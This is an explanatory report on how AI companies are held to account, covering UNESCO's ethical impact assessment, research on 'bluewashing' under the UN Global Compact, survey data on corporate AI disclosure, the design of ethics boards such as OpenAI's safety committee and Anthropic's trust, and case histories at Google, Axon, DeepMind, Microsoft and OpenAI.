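The most practical idea in the Recommendation is the Ethical Impact Assessment, a structured review of what an AI system could do to people, society and the environment. UNESCO agreed to develop a method for it. The Recommendation sets out what an assessment should cover but no strict order, though its requirements fall into a natural sequence. Suppose a phone company wants an AI system to decide which customers can buy a handset in instalments.

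1. The company justifies using AI at all. The method has to suit a legitimate aim, respect human rights and have a sound scientific basis. If a simple rule about missed payments predicts defaults just as well, the company has a weak case for a system that also analyses customers' locations and calls.
2. It works out who could suffer. The Recommendation mentions marginalised people, workers, privacy and the environment in particular. Recent immigrants might do badly here because they have short credit histories, and home addresses might act as a stand-in for ethnicity.
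3. It consults people outside the project team, including some of those whom the system will affect. A migrants' association might know that many newcomers share a phone contract, which would make their payment records misleading.
4. It tests the system before launch, in real-world conditions if necessary. Say that the system wrongly refuses 5% of all customers who would have paid on time, but 20% of the recent immigrants among them. The company now has a measured problem instead of a suspicion.
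5. It reduces the harm and gives people a way to object. It could remove the address data, send doubtful cases to a trained employee, and tell rejected customers why the system turned them down and whom to contact.
6. It monitors the system for as long as it runs, keeps records that an auditor can follow, and allows an outside review. If the 20% creeps back up after an update, someone should notice.

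A company that followed this procedure honestly would probably build a better system, but the procedure has no pass mark. The phone company could record the 20% figure, decide that it was acceptable and launch. Under the Recommendation, assessments should also be open to the public "where appropriate", so a company could easily keep an embarrassing one private. UNESCO's member states called for international standards with measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency, which could supply the missing pass mark.

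The assessment also suits the phone company better than it suits a frontier developer. An instalment-plan system has one purpose and a known set of customers. The second step has no obvious end for a general-purpose model, because the model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer will never hear about. OpenAI could assess a tutoring product for schools this way far more easily than the model underneath it.

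When Salesforce joined the Council, UNESCO announced that the partnership would include conducting impact assessments. But no Council member appears to have published a completed UNESCO assessment of a named product. Members may be doing these assessments privately or using their own methods. Still, the Council has been responsible for applying the assessment since at least February 2024. A published assessment that led a company to change a product would be better evidence of the Council's value than panels are.

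### Why are most frontier developers absent?

Microsoft is the only frontier developer known to sit on the Business Council. None of the others, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, seems to have given a reason for not joining.

The Council's history is probably a better explanation than a general reluctance to work with the United Nations. The Council grew out of the telecoms and business software industries in the Spanish-speaking world, and it spends much of its time on skills and everyday business practice. A company mainly worried that its next model could help someone build a weapon would learn little there, and may feel that the Forum already covers what it needs. Reluctance is unlikely to be the reason in Google's case at least, because the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google,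 as co-chair of that body, which is separate from the Council.

The United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, but the direct effect on companies should be small. Companies join the Council or sign agreements separately from their governments, and nothing public suggests that a company's place depends on its home country's membership of UNESCO. The United States was outside UNESCO when its members adopted the Recommendation, and rejoined only in 2023. The indirect effects are harder to predict. UNESCO will lose American funding, which may leave less staff time for the Council, and American companies may not want a prominent role in an organisation that their government has just left.

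### Do companies borrow the UN's good name?

Companies get publicity as soon as they join the Council. Telstra announced in a press release that it had joined "a select group of global organisations", and Quanam publicised its seat on the Uruguayan board in similar terms. Nobody has measured whether Council members treat people better as a result. The closest precedent that researchers have measured is the UN Global Compact, launched in 2000 for companies that promise to respect principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption.

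To join the Compact, a company needed only a letter from its chief executive supporting the principles. It then reported on its own progress, and nobody verified the reports. Critics called the result "bluewashing", after the colour of the UN flag.

Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested the accusation on 2,950 large American companies between 2000 and 2010, 42 of which had joined. They used ratings produced for investors, which give a company points for "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, and separate points for "concerns", such as hazardous waste or a labour scandal. A company can often acquire strengths cheaply but usually has to spend a lot to fix concerns. Earlier research supports this reading, at least for the environment, because it found that only the concern scores tracked actual pollution.

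Self-selection was a problem here too, since future members already had more strengths and more concerns. Berliner and Prakash therefore compared the change in each member's scores after joining with the change at non-members over the same years. Relative to non-members, companies that joined gained about 1.1 strengths on average, but also about half a concern. When they matched each member with five non-members of similar size and profit, both effects shrank by about a third. They concluded that members were taking cheap, visible steps and avoiding the expensive ones.

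The evidence that members failed to reduce their concerns is stronger than the evidence that membership worsened them. There were only 42 members, and a company may join because it expects trouble. Joining may also attract attention, leading analysts to notice problems they would otherwise have missed. Berliner and Prakash checked for this and still found the extra concerns, though with weaker statistical support.

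The Compact does not seem to have answered the study directly, but its executive director, Georg Kell, had already defended the design in 2010. He said it kept the entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join and learn from others. This is a fair reason to admit them, but it does not explain why their records failed to improve after they joined. When UN inspectors criticised the lack of entry criteria and effective monitoring, the Compact replied that it had excluded more than 2,000 companies (Common Dreams, 2011). But Berliner and Prakash point out that the Compact expelled companies for repeatedly failing to file a report, which is little evidence of how the remaining members behaved.

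Later evidence is more mixed. Li and Wu (2020), in *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?*, followed companies around the world from 2007 to 2015 and measured harmful incidents instead of ratings. Privately owned companies had significantly fewer incidents after joining the Compact, while companies listed on a stock exchange did not. A voluntary UN programme can therefore accompany real improvement in some companies, but all six Business Council members that Quanam names are listed companies, the group for which the study found no significant reduction.

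As far as the public can tell, the Council also requires less of its members than the Compact did. The Compact required a regular report and removed companies that never sent one, but neither the Council nor the 2024 agreement has a known equivalent. The Council's small size is an advantage, because UNESCO's staff can follow a dozen companies far more closely than several thousand. An annual public report from each member, with an outsider checking a few of the claims, would be a cheap way to use that advantage.

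### What companies disclose about their AI

UNESCO recently came closer to monitoring companies when it and the Thomson Reuters Foundation built a survey based on the Recommendation and applied it to 2,972 companies in eleven sectors. An AI model read each company's public reports, policies and web pages and filled in the survey where it found explicit evidence. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and the companies could correct or add to their entries.

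The results suggest that companies find it easier to announce AI governance than to show how it works. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 43.7% of the companies had published an AI strategy and 40% reported that their board or a committee oversees AI. But only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, and 2.7% reported keeping a formal register of the AI models they use. About 72% reported no impact assessment, and 7% reported one that covered human rights.

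These figures measure only what companies disclose. Thomson Reuters conflated disclosure with practice when it wrote that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", since some of those companies may conduct assessments without disclosing them. The lack of disclosure is still a problem, because investors and customers cannot take account of safeguards they cannot see.

Only 13% of the companies claimed to follow a named AI governance framework. Of these, 53% cited the EU's AI Act, 12% a framework from the US standards agency NIST, and 10% international technical standards. UNESCO's Recommendation was also an option in the survey but ranked below these three, so at most about 40 of the 2,972 companies named it. Although UNESCO's own Recommendation is voluntary, the study treats the AI Act's lead as a strong argument for mandatory reporting, on the grounds that companies are more likely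 to follow a framework when the law requires it. Some of that lead reflects the Act's reach, since it also covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU.

The study does not show whether Council members do better than other companies, because it reports results by sector and region, not by company. Telefónica appears in three of its eight case studies, but a case study of a willing company does not show how it compares with others. Companies in communication services, the sector that includes telecoms, were the most likely to cite a framework, at 34.4%, against 2.9% in energy. A Council with several telecoms members would therefore score well on this measure even if it had no effect on them.

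Only 3.8% of companies in the sample claimed to have their own AI ethics committee. Size seems to matter, since 16.4% of companies worth $50 billion or more reported some kind of independent AI ethics resource, compared with 6% of the smallest.

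## How is a corporate AI ethics board set up?

A corporate AI ethics board can be anything from a group of outsiders who meet twice a year to a committee that can stop a product launch. Much of the difference comes from choices the company makes when it sets up the board. Schuett and colleagues sort these choices into responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They argue from examples and did not measure whether one design prevents more harm than another, but their analysis is a good guide to how a board can fail.

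### The five design choices

A company has to decide what its board is for. The board could advise the directors, oversee the release of models and research, help assess risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethics principles, or serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Overseeing releases is probably the most direct way to reduce harm, because the company can still fix or withhold a dangerous model before the public has it. Helping with risk assessments is less straightforward, because a safety team that expects the board to catch its mistakes may check less carefully. This is dangerous when the board only has time for a quick look.

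A board's legal structure can be internal or external. A company controls an internal board's membership and can close it down. Meta's Oversight Board is an elaborate example of an external one. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees, the trust funds a second company, and that company contracts with the people who decide cases. An external board is more independent, and its contract with the company can make its decisions binding, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring a decision is liability for breach of contract. A developer that expected to earn $500 million from a launch might be willing to pay $50 million in damages. Schuett and colleagues also expect few companies to give up this much control.

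Whoever appoints the members can shape the board for years. A company that fills every vacancy can gradually replace critics with friends, so a board that chooses its own new members is more independent. Members also need protection from dismissal over decisions the company dislikes, and enough time to do the work. Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, paid members of its former ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and the board held two official meetings a year. That schedule may allow enough time to comment on a set of principles, but far too little to check a model before launch.

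Voting rules can settle a decision in advance. If a ten-member board needs eight votes to object to a launch, any three members can prevent an objection. A board that can meet only when the company asks it to may miss an emergency. The company must also decide whether the board's decisions are binding and who can override them. One option is to let the company's directors override the ethics board only with a majority as large as the ethics board's own. A board without binding powers can still publish its advice, and its members can threaten to resign. These tactics work best on a company that fears bad publicity or losing staff.

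Finally, a board needs money and information. A company that renews the budget every year can use it as leverage over the board. To reduce that risk, Meta funded its Oversight Board several years in advance, with a budget of $20 million a year. A budget also lets a board commission its own test of a model instead of relying entirely on the company's account.

### What directors owe to shareholders and the public

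A company's board of directors has the final say on most important decisions, whatever the ethics board recommends. In an ordinary American corporation, only the shareholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them, and directors often receive part of their pay in shares. Lawyers disagree about how far directors may favour anyone else, but Anthropic argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that all the main ways of holding directors to account push them towards the shareholders' financial interests. However, Fried and Reiter (2026) write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that managers can usually get away with giving up profit for the public good if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional.

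A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must, under Delaware law, balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic has this status, and so does OpenAI's for-profit arm. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

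Public benefit corporation status matters most when safety costs money. Directors of an ordinary corporation who wanted to delay a risky model would normally defend the delay as good for shareholders, perhaps because it avoided lawsuits. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also cite the harm to people who will never buy the product. But neither the law nor the courts have set out how directors should weigh the three interests when they conflict, so directors could probably defend an early launch as well. Members of the public cannot vote the directors out or sue them for weighing the interests badly, so the status does little to restrain directors who don't want to be careful.

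OpenAI's for-profit arm has a stricter rule in its charter. On safety and security issues, its directors must consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, whose approval OpenAI needed for its 2025 restructuring, apparently insisted on this.

### Staff committees and outside advisers

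The table compares five bodies. The first three entries date from 2022 and 2023, and those arrangements may have changed.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What information it gets | Can it block a release? | Known use of its powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AETHER committee (staff) | The company | Inside access, with engineers in working groups | No, it advises | Little public detail |
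| DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee (staff) | The company | Inside access | Unclear | A key role in the release of AlphaFold |
| Axon's Ethics & Equity Advisory Council (outside advisers) | Unclear | Mostly what the company shares | No, it gives feedback | Comments on a limited number of products |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (directors of the controlling non-profit) | The non-profit's board | It supervises safety evaluations | Yes | No publicly known veto |
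| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (independent trustees) | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Advance notice of certain major actions | No | It has elected several directors |

Staff committees, such as IBM's AI Ethics Board, are the easiest boards to create and to abolish. Microsoft's AETHER committee had about twenty members and regularly invited engineers to its working groups, so it could learn about a product from the people building it. DeepMind's committee oversaw the company's human rights policy and helped decide how to release AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A staff committee can therefore influence a major release, though the AlphaFold case doesn't show that it could have stopped one.

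Outside advisers are freer to criticise a company because their careers do not depend on it, but they usually see less and have no vote. Their boards can also be short-lived. Google closed its advisory council a week after announcing it, and nine of the eleven members of Axon's first board resigned in 2022. Axon's replacement council had eleven members in the United States and seven in Britain, and focused on racial equity. Such advisers may notice harms that engineers would overlook, if the company asks them about the right product early enough.

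### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has the strongest formal power of the five. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the for-profit arm and appoints all of its directors. Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was leaving the committee and that it, having previously been able only to make recommendations, would gain authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches.

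When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the two attorneys general required the Foundation to keep the committee, with a veto over the for-profit arm's actions on safety and security. They defined safety and security issues to include all the actions and decisions of the committee's members. This definition would make it hard for the company to argue that a disputed launch was a business matter rather than a safety one.

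In November 2025, Fortune (2025) described a four-person panel led by Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter. Kolter said its work covered far more than existential risks, so the panel could in principle object to a badly designed chatbot that harms people's mental health or to a model that could help someone make weapons. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

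The committee's weakness is its limited independence from the company it supervises. As of April 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the for-profit arm's board. A committee member might therefore approve a launch plan as a company director and then have to judge for the committee whether the launch is safe. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Altman selected the current board, and Fried considers these directors no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. Christiano's appointment makes the committee slightly more independent, since he only observes the for-profit arm's board and has no vote there.

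The committee does not appear to have publicly blocked a release. OpenAI may fix problems early because it expects the committee would otherwise refuse, or the committee may never have seriously objected. A yearly count of the delays and extra safeguards the committee had requested would help outsiders tell which explanation is right.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, but it has no vote on individual products. It holds this power through a special class of shares that carries no right to profits. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and the trustees now choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic.

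loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described how this worked in early October. The trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats on the board, but one of the four had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, entitled to break a tie. The trust had the power to appoint a majority, but the majority did not exist. It was short of trustees as well. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that Stubbs's appointment in October filled one of two vacancies.

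The current trustees are Stubbs; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity. Only Shah remains from the original five. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This seems fair, although the trustees could compensate by electing directors who know AI safety well or by seeking expert advice.

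The trust's rights to information are only partly public. The company must tell the trust in advance about certain actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. It is unclear whether trustees also see safety test results before an ordinary release. Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that trustees advise the board and management but have no authority over strategy or daily management.

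Anthropic's planned share sale would create a source of power to rival the trust. A company owned by the seven co-founders would receive a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including electing the directors the trust does not choose. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that this share lapses once the company holding it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could matter more as the founders leave.

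A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change or abolish the trust without the trustees' consent. In May, before the filing, Fried and Reiter called this a "kill switch" and argued that investors' power to remove trustees would stop them from going too far. However, Mowshowitz reads the later filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the people best placed to remove the trustees are those whose work the trustees are supposed to check.

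### One dangerous model under four designs

Suppose a company plans to release a model in two weeks. A reviewer finds that the model can help an unskilled person break into a water plant's control systems, and engineers need six weeks to fix it. Waiting for the fix would delay the launch by four weeks and postpone $200 million in revenue, at $50 million a week.

An outside adviser depends on the company to share the finding. Suppose the company does so promptly and the adviser recommends waiting. Executives can agree, or they can block the most obvious dangerous requests and launch on time. If they decide to launch, the adviser can resign in protest, but a confidentiality agreement may prevent a full explanation, and publishing the details could help an attacker. The model still comes out on day 14 unless the executives change their minds.

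A staff committee would probably hear about the problem sooner. Its members know the reviewer, can get engineers to reproduce the fault within days, and can explain exactly why a partial fix would fail. Executives will find this harder to dismiss than a general warning from outside, so a good committee might persuade them. But they can still overrule the committee, which then has little recourse, and its members may hesitate to press the point with the people who decide their pay and promotion.

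A committee of directors with veto power can hold the model back until the company has fixed and retested it. At OpenAI, the directors could not treat the $200 million as a reason against the delay. The most likely failure is that the committee gets late or misleading information. If management reports the problem on day 12 and promises that a partial fix is enough, part-time members have two days to decide whether to believe it. A veto also works only if the committee acts in time. Requiring the committee's approval for every launch would be safer, because a late report would then delay the release instead of shortening the review.

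A trust that can only replace directors would find it hardest to delay a launch. The trustees can urge the directors to order a delay, and directors who owe their seats to the trust may well listen. If they refuse, the trustees can remove them, but need to have replacements ready. A trust that has filled all four of its seats on a board of seven, and then removes two of those directors for wanting to launch, has less influence over the decision until it replaces them. Its two remaining directors are outnumbered by the three whom other shareholders chose. The new directors must then learn about the problem, meet and vote. Expecting all this to happen before day 14 seems optimistic, since Anthropic's trust had left a seat empty for more than four months. Such a trust has most of its influence long before the crisis, when it chooses directors who would delay a dangerous model without being asked.

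### Independence or inside knowledge?

The four cases show why companies cannot simply choose the most independent board. Outsiders are freer to say no, but they depend on the company for information about what they are reviewing. Managers can leave out an awkward result, deliver it late or bury it in a long document, sometimes without meaning to. Insiders know which engineer to ask and when an answer sounds wrong, but they work for the company, may own its shares, and may have spent months on the product they are supposed to question.

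A board can also become less independent after it is set up. In August 2026 one of Anthropic's trustees, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but other trustees may now see the company as a possible employer. A waiting period before former trustees could join the company would be an easy precaution.

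Fried and Reiter argue that independent directors appointed to guard a company's mission can also do too much, because they answer to nobody and bear none of the costs. Critics usually worry that such directors will do too little. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors, there to protect its social mission, tried in 2021 to end sales by its Israeli licensee. Unilever, the parent company, responded by giving the licensee the right to keep selling there indefinitely. Fried and Reiter see a similar pattern at OpenAI. The non-profit's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, apparently in part over safety, and reversed the decision within days after about 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave.

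These cases show the risk of drastic action, but they are weak evidence against independent review of releases, because there are only two and neither involved a veto over a single product. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatens everyone's job and shares, while a four-week delay with a clear technical reason gives staff much less to rebel against. OpenAI's directors also seem to have misjudged how their employees would react, so knowing the company better might have helped them as much as being less independent.

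A company can get some of both advantages by giving outsiders the power to decide and insiders a protected way to inform them. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some members of an ethics board could attend research teams' meetings, and that the board could invite safety engineers to explain test results. The board can also pay for outside tests and compare them with the company's. Above all, the reviewer who found the fault should be able to contact the board without permission from the managers responsible for the launch date.

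## Do ethics boards change what companies do?

Companies seem to follow an ethics board's advice mainly when they give up little by doing so, or when investors, engineers or the public want the same thing. The public record is small and overrepresents disputes, because the press reports when a board resigns but not when it quietly persuades an engineer.

| Board or team | What it advised | What the company did | How far the board caused it |
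|---|---|---|---|
| Google's outside council, 2019 | Nothing | Closed it after nine days | Not applicable |
| Axon's ethics board, 2019 | Keep face recognition off body cameras | Agreed, then began a trial in 2025 | Probably a good deal |
| Axon's ethics board, 2022 | Do not test Taser drones | Announced a larger plan, then halted it | Not by its advice, but by resigning |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers, 2018 | Be clear about ties to Google's parent company | Moved the health team into Google | Very little |
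| Microsoft's ethics and society team, 2022 | Protect artists from an image generator | Launched it, with disputed changes | Unclear |
| OpenAI's expert council, 2025 | Which parental controls to build first, and how to word alerts | Used the advice | Some, on details |
| OpenAI's expert council, 2025–26 | Warned against erotic chats | Carried on, then shelved the plan | Partly, at most |

### Google's council and the reviews that replaced it

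Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The eight members included a philosopher, a privacy researcher and a former diplomat. According to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), they would meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and Google would publish a summary of the discussions.

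Time reported that within a week one member had declined the invitation and Google staff were petitioning against another. Android Police (2019) traced the uproar to the choice of Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it started work.

The council never advised Google on anything, so this episode is not evidence of whether Google would have listened, though people often cite it as proof that ethics boards fail. The failure was in the choice of members. An employee protest helped end the council, which MIT Technology Review (2019) had described as a way for Google to handle ethical problems without scandals or employee protests. Anna Lauren Hoffmann, an information scholar, argued in MIT Technology Review afterwards that Google should give more power to employees who stand up for vulnerable groups.

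Google later relied on an internal team, Responsible Innovation, to check projects against its AI principles. The team carried out more than 500 reviews in a year, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, which summarises reporting by Wired. The team may also have influenced Google's Bard chatbot, which made limited use of personal pronouns so that users would be less likely to think of it as a person. HyScaler's *Discover Google AI Ethics Team Crumbles As Leader Departs And Faces Restructuring* attributes this choice to the team, citing a Google technical paper. HyScaler is a software vendor, so the evidence is second-hand. The change was small, but it is the kind one would expect an effective internal team to achieve.

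The team's founder, Jen Gennai, left in early 2024, and Google moved 90% of the team's staff to its trust and safety division, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. That April, Google also moved the responsible-AI teams in its research division into Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. Google said in *Building for our AI future* that this would bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled".

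Two years later Google moved people the other way. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave DeepMind for the global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and access to new models, and would find it harder to spot threats in them (Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports this worry). Staff voiced these fears before the move, which was due in early September, so they are not evidence of its effects. But if Google was right in 2024 that reviewers work better close to the models, it should expect the move to make their work less effective.

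Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an internal Launch Review forum at DeepMind that approves model releases. The 2019 council would never have had that power. The report also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet directors, which advises on long-term risks and opportunities. Google does not appear to have published how often the Launch Review forum has refused or delayed a release.

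### Axon took the board's advice, then ignored it

Axon's ethics board provides the best evidence on both sides of this question, because Axon followed its advice once and defied it once. In June 2019 the board advised Axon not to put face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. The board argued that the technology was too unreliable for this use and performed worse on women and people of colour.

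The board probably deserves much of the credit. Axon accepted a specific recommendation in public, which made it awkward to change course later. The members who resigned in 2022 also wrote, in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), that "for a time" they had seen their influence in some of Axon's decisions. But the advice was easy to follow because Axon had no face recognition revenue from its cameras to give up, the technology worked poorly, and San Francisco had just banned its own agencies from using it.

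Axon held back for about six years. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the old board, objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate and expert vetting. Face recognition had become more accurate by then, so Axon might have changed its mind even with the old board in place, but the board could have asked for the test results first.

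In 2022, Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against a small trial of a police drone armed with a Taser, according to AI News. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much bigger plan to put Taser drones in schools and other likely targets and surround those places with cameras streaming live video. Fortune (2022) reported Smith's suggestion that a drone could ram the attacker if its Taser failed.

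Friedman told The Markup (2023), "I begged Rick not to go public", because Axon's operating principles required it to consult the board first. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* quotes Friedman calling the idea "crackpot" because a drone cannot fly through a closed classroom door. Nine members resigned on 6 June, four days after the announcement. Schuett and colleagues count eleven members before the resignations, but the 8–4 vote implies twelve, the number most press reports give.

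Axon halted the project the same day (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). Given the timing, the resignations very likely caused the halt, perhaps with help from the wider public criticism. The board's majority had asked for this outcome, but its vote had achieved nothing. Unfortunately, board members can resign only once. These members had known that they were "advisory only" and had put up with earlier rejections, so they used their one real threat on the case they thought the worst. In 2023, with those members gone and a new advisory council in place, Axon bought a company that makes military drones.

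### DeepMind's health reviewers

DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, set up a panel of unpaid independent reviewers for its health business in 2016. The former British MP Julian Huppert chaired the panel. The business made Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients with signs of acute kidney injury. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to build the app.

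The reviewers had unusual freedom for outsiders. They could commission their own checks, and they published annual reports criticising the company that funded their work. In their first report, published in July 2017, they said the original agreement with the Royal Free lacked clarity. That same week, Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law in sharing the records. DeepMind admitted mistakes and promised to be more open, but it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the panel, because the regulator was making the same complaint with legal force.

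The second report is a clearer test of the panel's influence, because no regulator was pressing the same point at the time. In June 2018 the reviewers urged DeepMind to explain its business model and its relationship with Alphabet, since patients might worry about where their data would end up. That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, and the panel ended. DeepMind said a panel built for a British project would not suit a global one. That may be partly true, but Google could have created a larger panel, and no outside body with similar access seems to have replaced it. The reviewers had identified the issue that mattered most to the public, but they had almost no effect on the outcome.

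### Microsoft's reviews and the team it cut

Microsoft's AETHER committee has the best claim to having changed what its company does. In 2018 Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped lead the committee, told a conference that the company had given up "significant sales" because of its advice. He did not name the customers or the amounts. If he was right, the committee had real influence, because a company would rarely give up significant sales for show. But Horvitz had an interest in the committee's reputation, and nobody outside Microsoft could check his claim.

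The company later built a more formal system around its Office of Responsible AI. Employees must refer "sensitive uses" of AI, such as those that could cause injury or deny someone a job or a loan, for extra review. Microsoft reported in 2024 that staff had made about 900 such referrals since 2019, including about 300 in 2023. In June 2022 it announced that it would withdraw software meant to read people's emotions from their faces, saying that scientists do not agree on what emotions are or how faces express them. Withdrawing a product that customers used is better evidence of change than a set of principles, although the feature was scientifically weak and probably a tiny part of Microsoft's revenue.

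A separate ethics and society team at Microsoft helped designers apply the company's principles to particular products. It had about 30 members in 2020. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had cut the team to about seven in autumn 2022 and then abolished it during a round of 10,000 redundancies. An executive had told the team in 2022 that Microsoft's leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly.

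The team had warned that an image generator built on OpenAI's technology could take work away from artists, and proposed blocking users from entering living artists' names. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without this protection, but Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the team's memo. Both accounts could be true if the company made smaller changes. The Office of Responsible AI and AETHER survived, so the cut did not end Microsoft's ethics reviews, but it removed the group that worked with designers before a product reached review, when changes are easiest to make.

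### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI announced its expert council on well-being on 14 October 2025, when it was facing lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users. The council advises on healthy use of the chatbot, particularly by teenagers. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight founding members, mostly specialists in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed only six. Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski were missing, and OpenAI does not seem to have explained why.

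The council has only advisory power. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that it would "remain responsible for the decisions we make". The company said that while building parental controls, it asked individual members which controls to build first and how to tell parents that their child might be in distress, and that their comments shaped the tone of the alerts. This is believable, and the advice may have helped some families. But OpenAI had already decided to build the controls, so the experts influenced only how it carried out that decision.

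The council faced a much harder test hours after the announcement, when Sam Altman posted that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. The post surprised OpenAI's own staff, according to The Decoder. The council had first met only a week before, so it can hardly have had time to study the plan. When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Fortune (2025) reported that he also drew a comparison with R-rated films, which adults may watch and children may not.

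The council unanimously opposed the plan, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation. Members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find a way to use the adult mode. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The concern about children had a factual basis, since OpenAI's age checks at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults.

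OpenAI kept working on the feature. It had planned to launch in December 2025, then moved the date to early 2026, and in March shelved the project indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) sets out several causes that were all operating at once:

- Investors saw a small potential gain and a large risk to OpenAI's reputation.
- Some employees doubted that erotic chat had anything to do with the company's mission.
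- Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out.
- The age checks were still making too many mistakes.
- The advisers had warned about users' mental health.

It seems most likely that the council contributed to the delay but could not have brought it about without employees and investors. OpenAI said it was delaying adult mode because it wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment, which is very close to what the council had been worried about. The council may also have given employees and investors better arguments. However, its unanimous advice alone had not stopped the work, and heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reported that investors' criticism and internal resistance were decisive. Android Authority also attributed the decision to staff and investors.

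OpenAI has not formally given up on an adult content option for ChatGPT. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the feature still had no launch date. If OpenAI revives it, the council's response will be informative, especially if OpenAI has solved the age-check problem and investors no longer object. The company will then have fewer other reasons to wait and will have to choose between the council's advice and the product.

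### What ethics staff told researchers

Disputes that reach the newspapers are unusual, so researchers have tried to learn about more ordinary cases by interviewing people whose job is to raise ethical problems inside technology companies.

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed "ethics owners", their term for employees responsible for turning a company's stated values into working practice. They found that these employees had to work within three assumptions common in Silicon Valley: that talented engineers can be trusted to sort problems out, that most problems have technical fixes, and that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. An ethics owner who wants to be heard therefore tends to propose a tool or a checklist, and finds it much harder to propose that the company not build the product at all.

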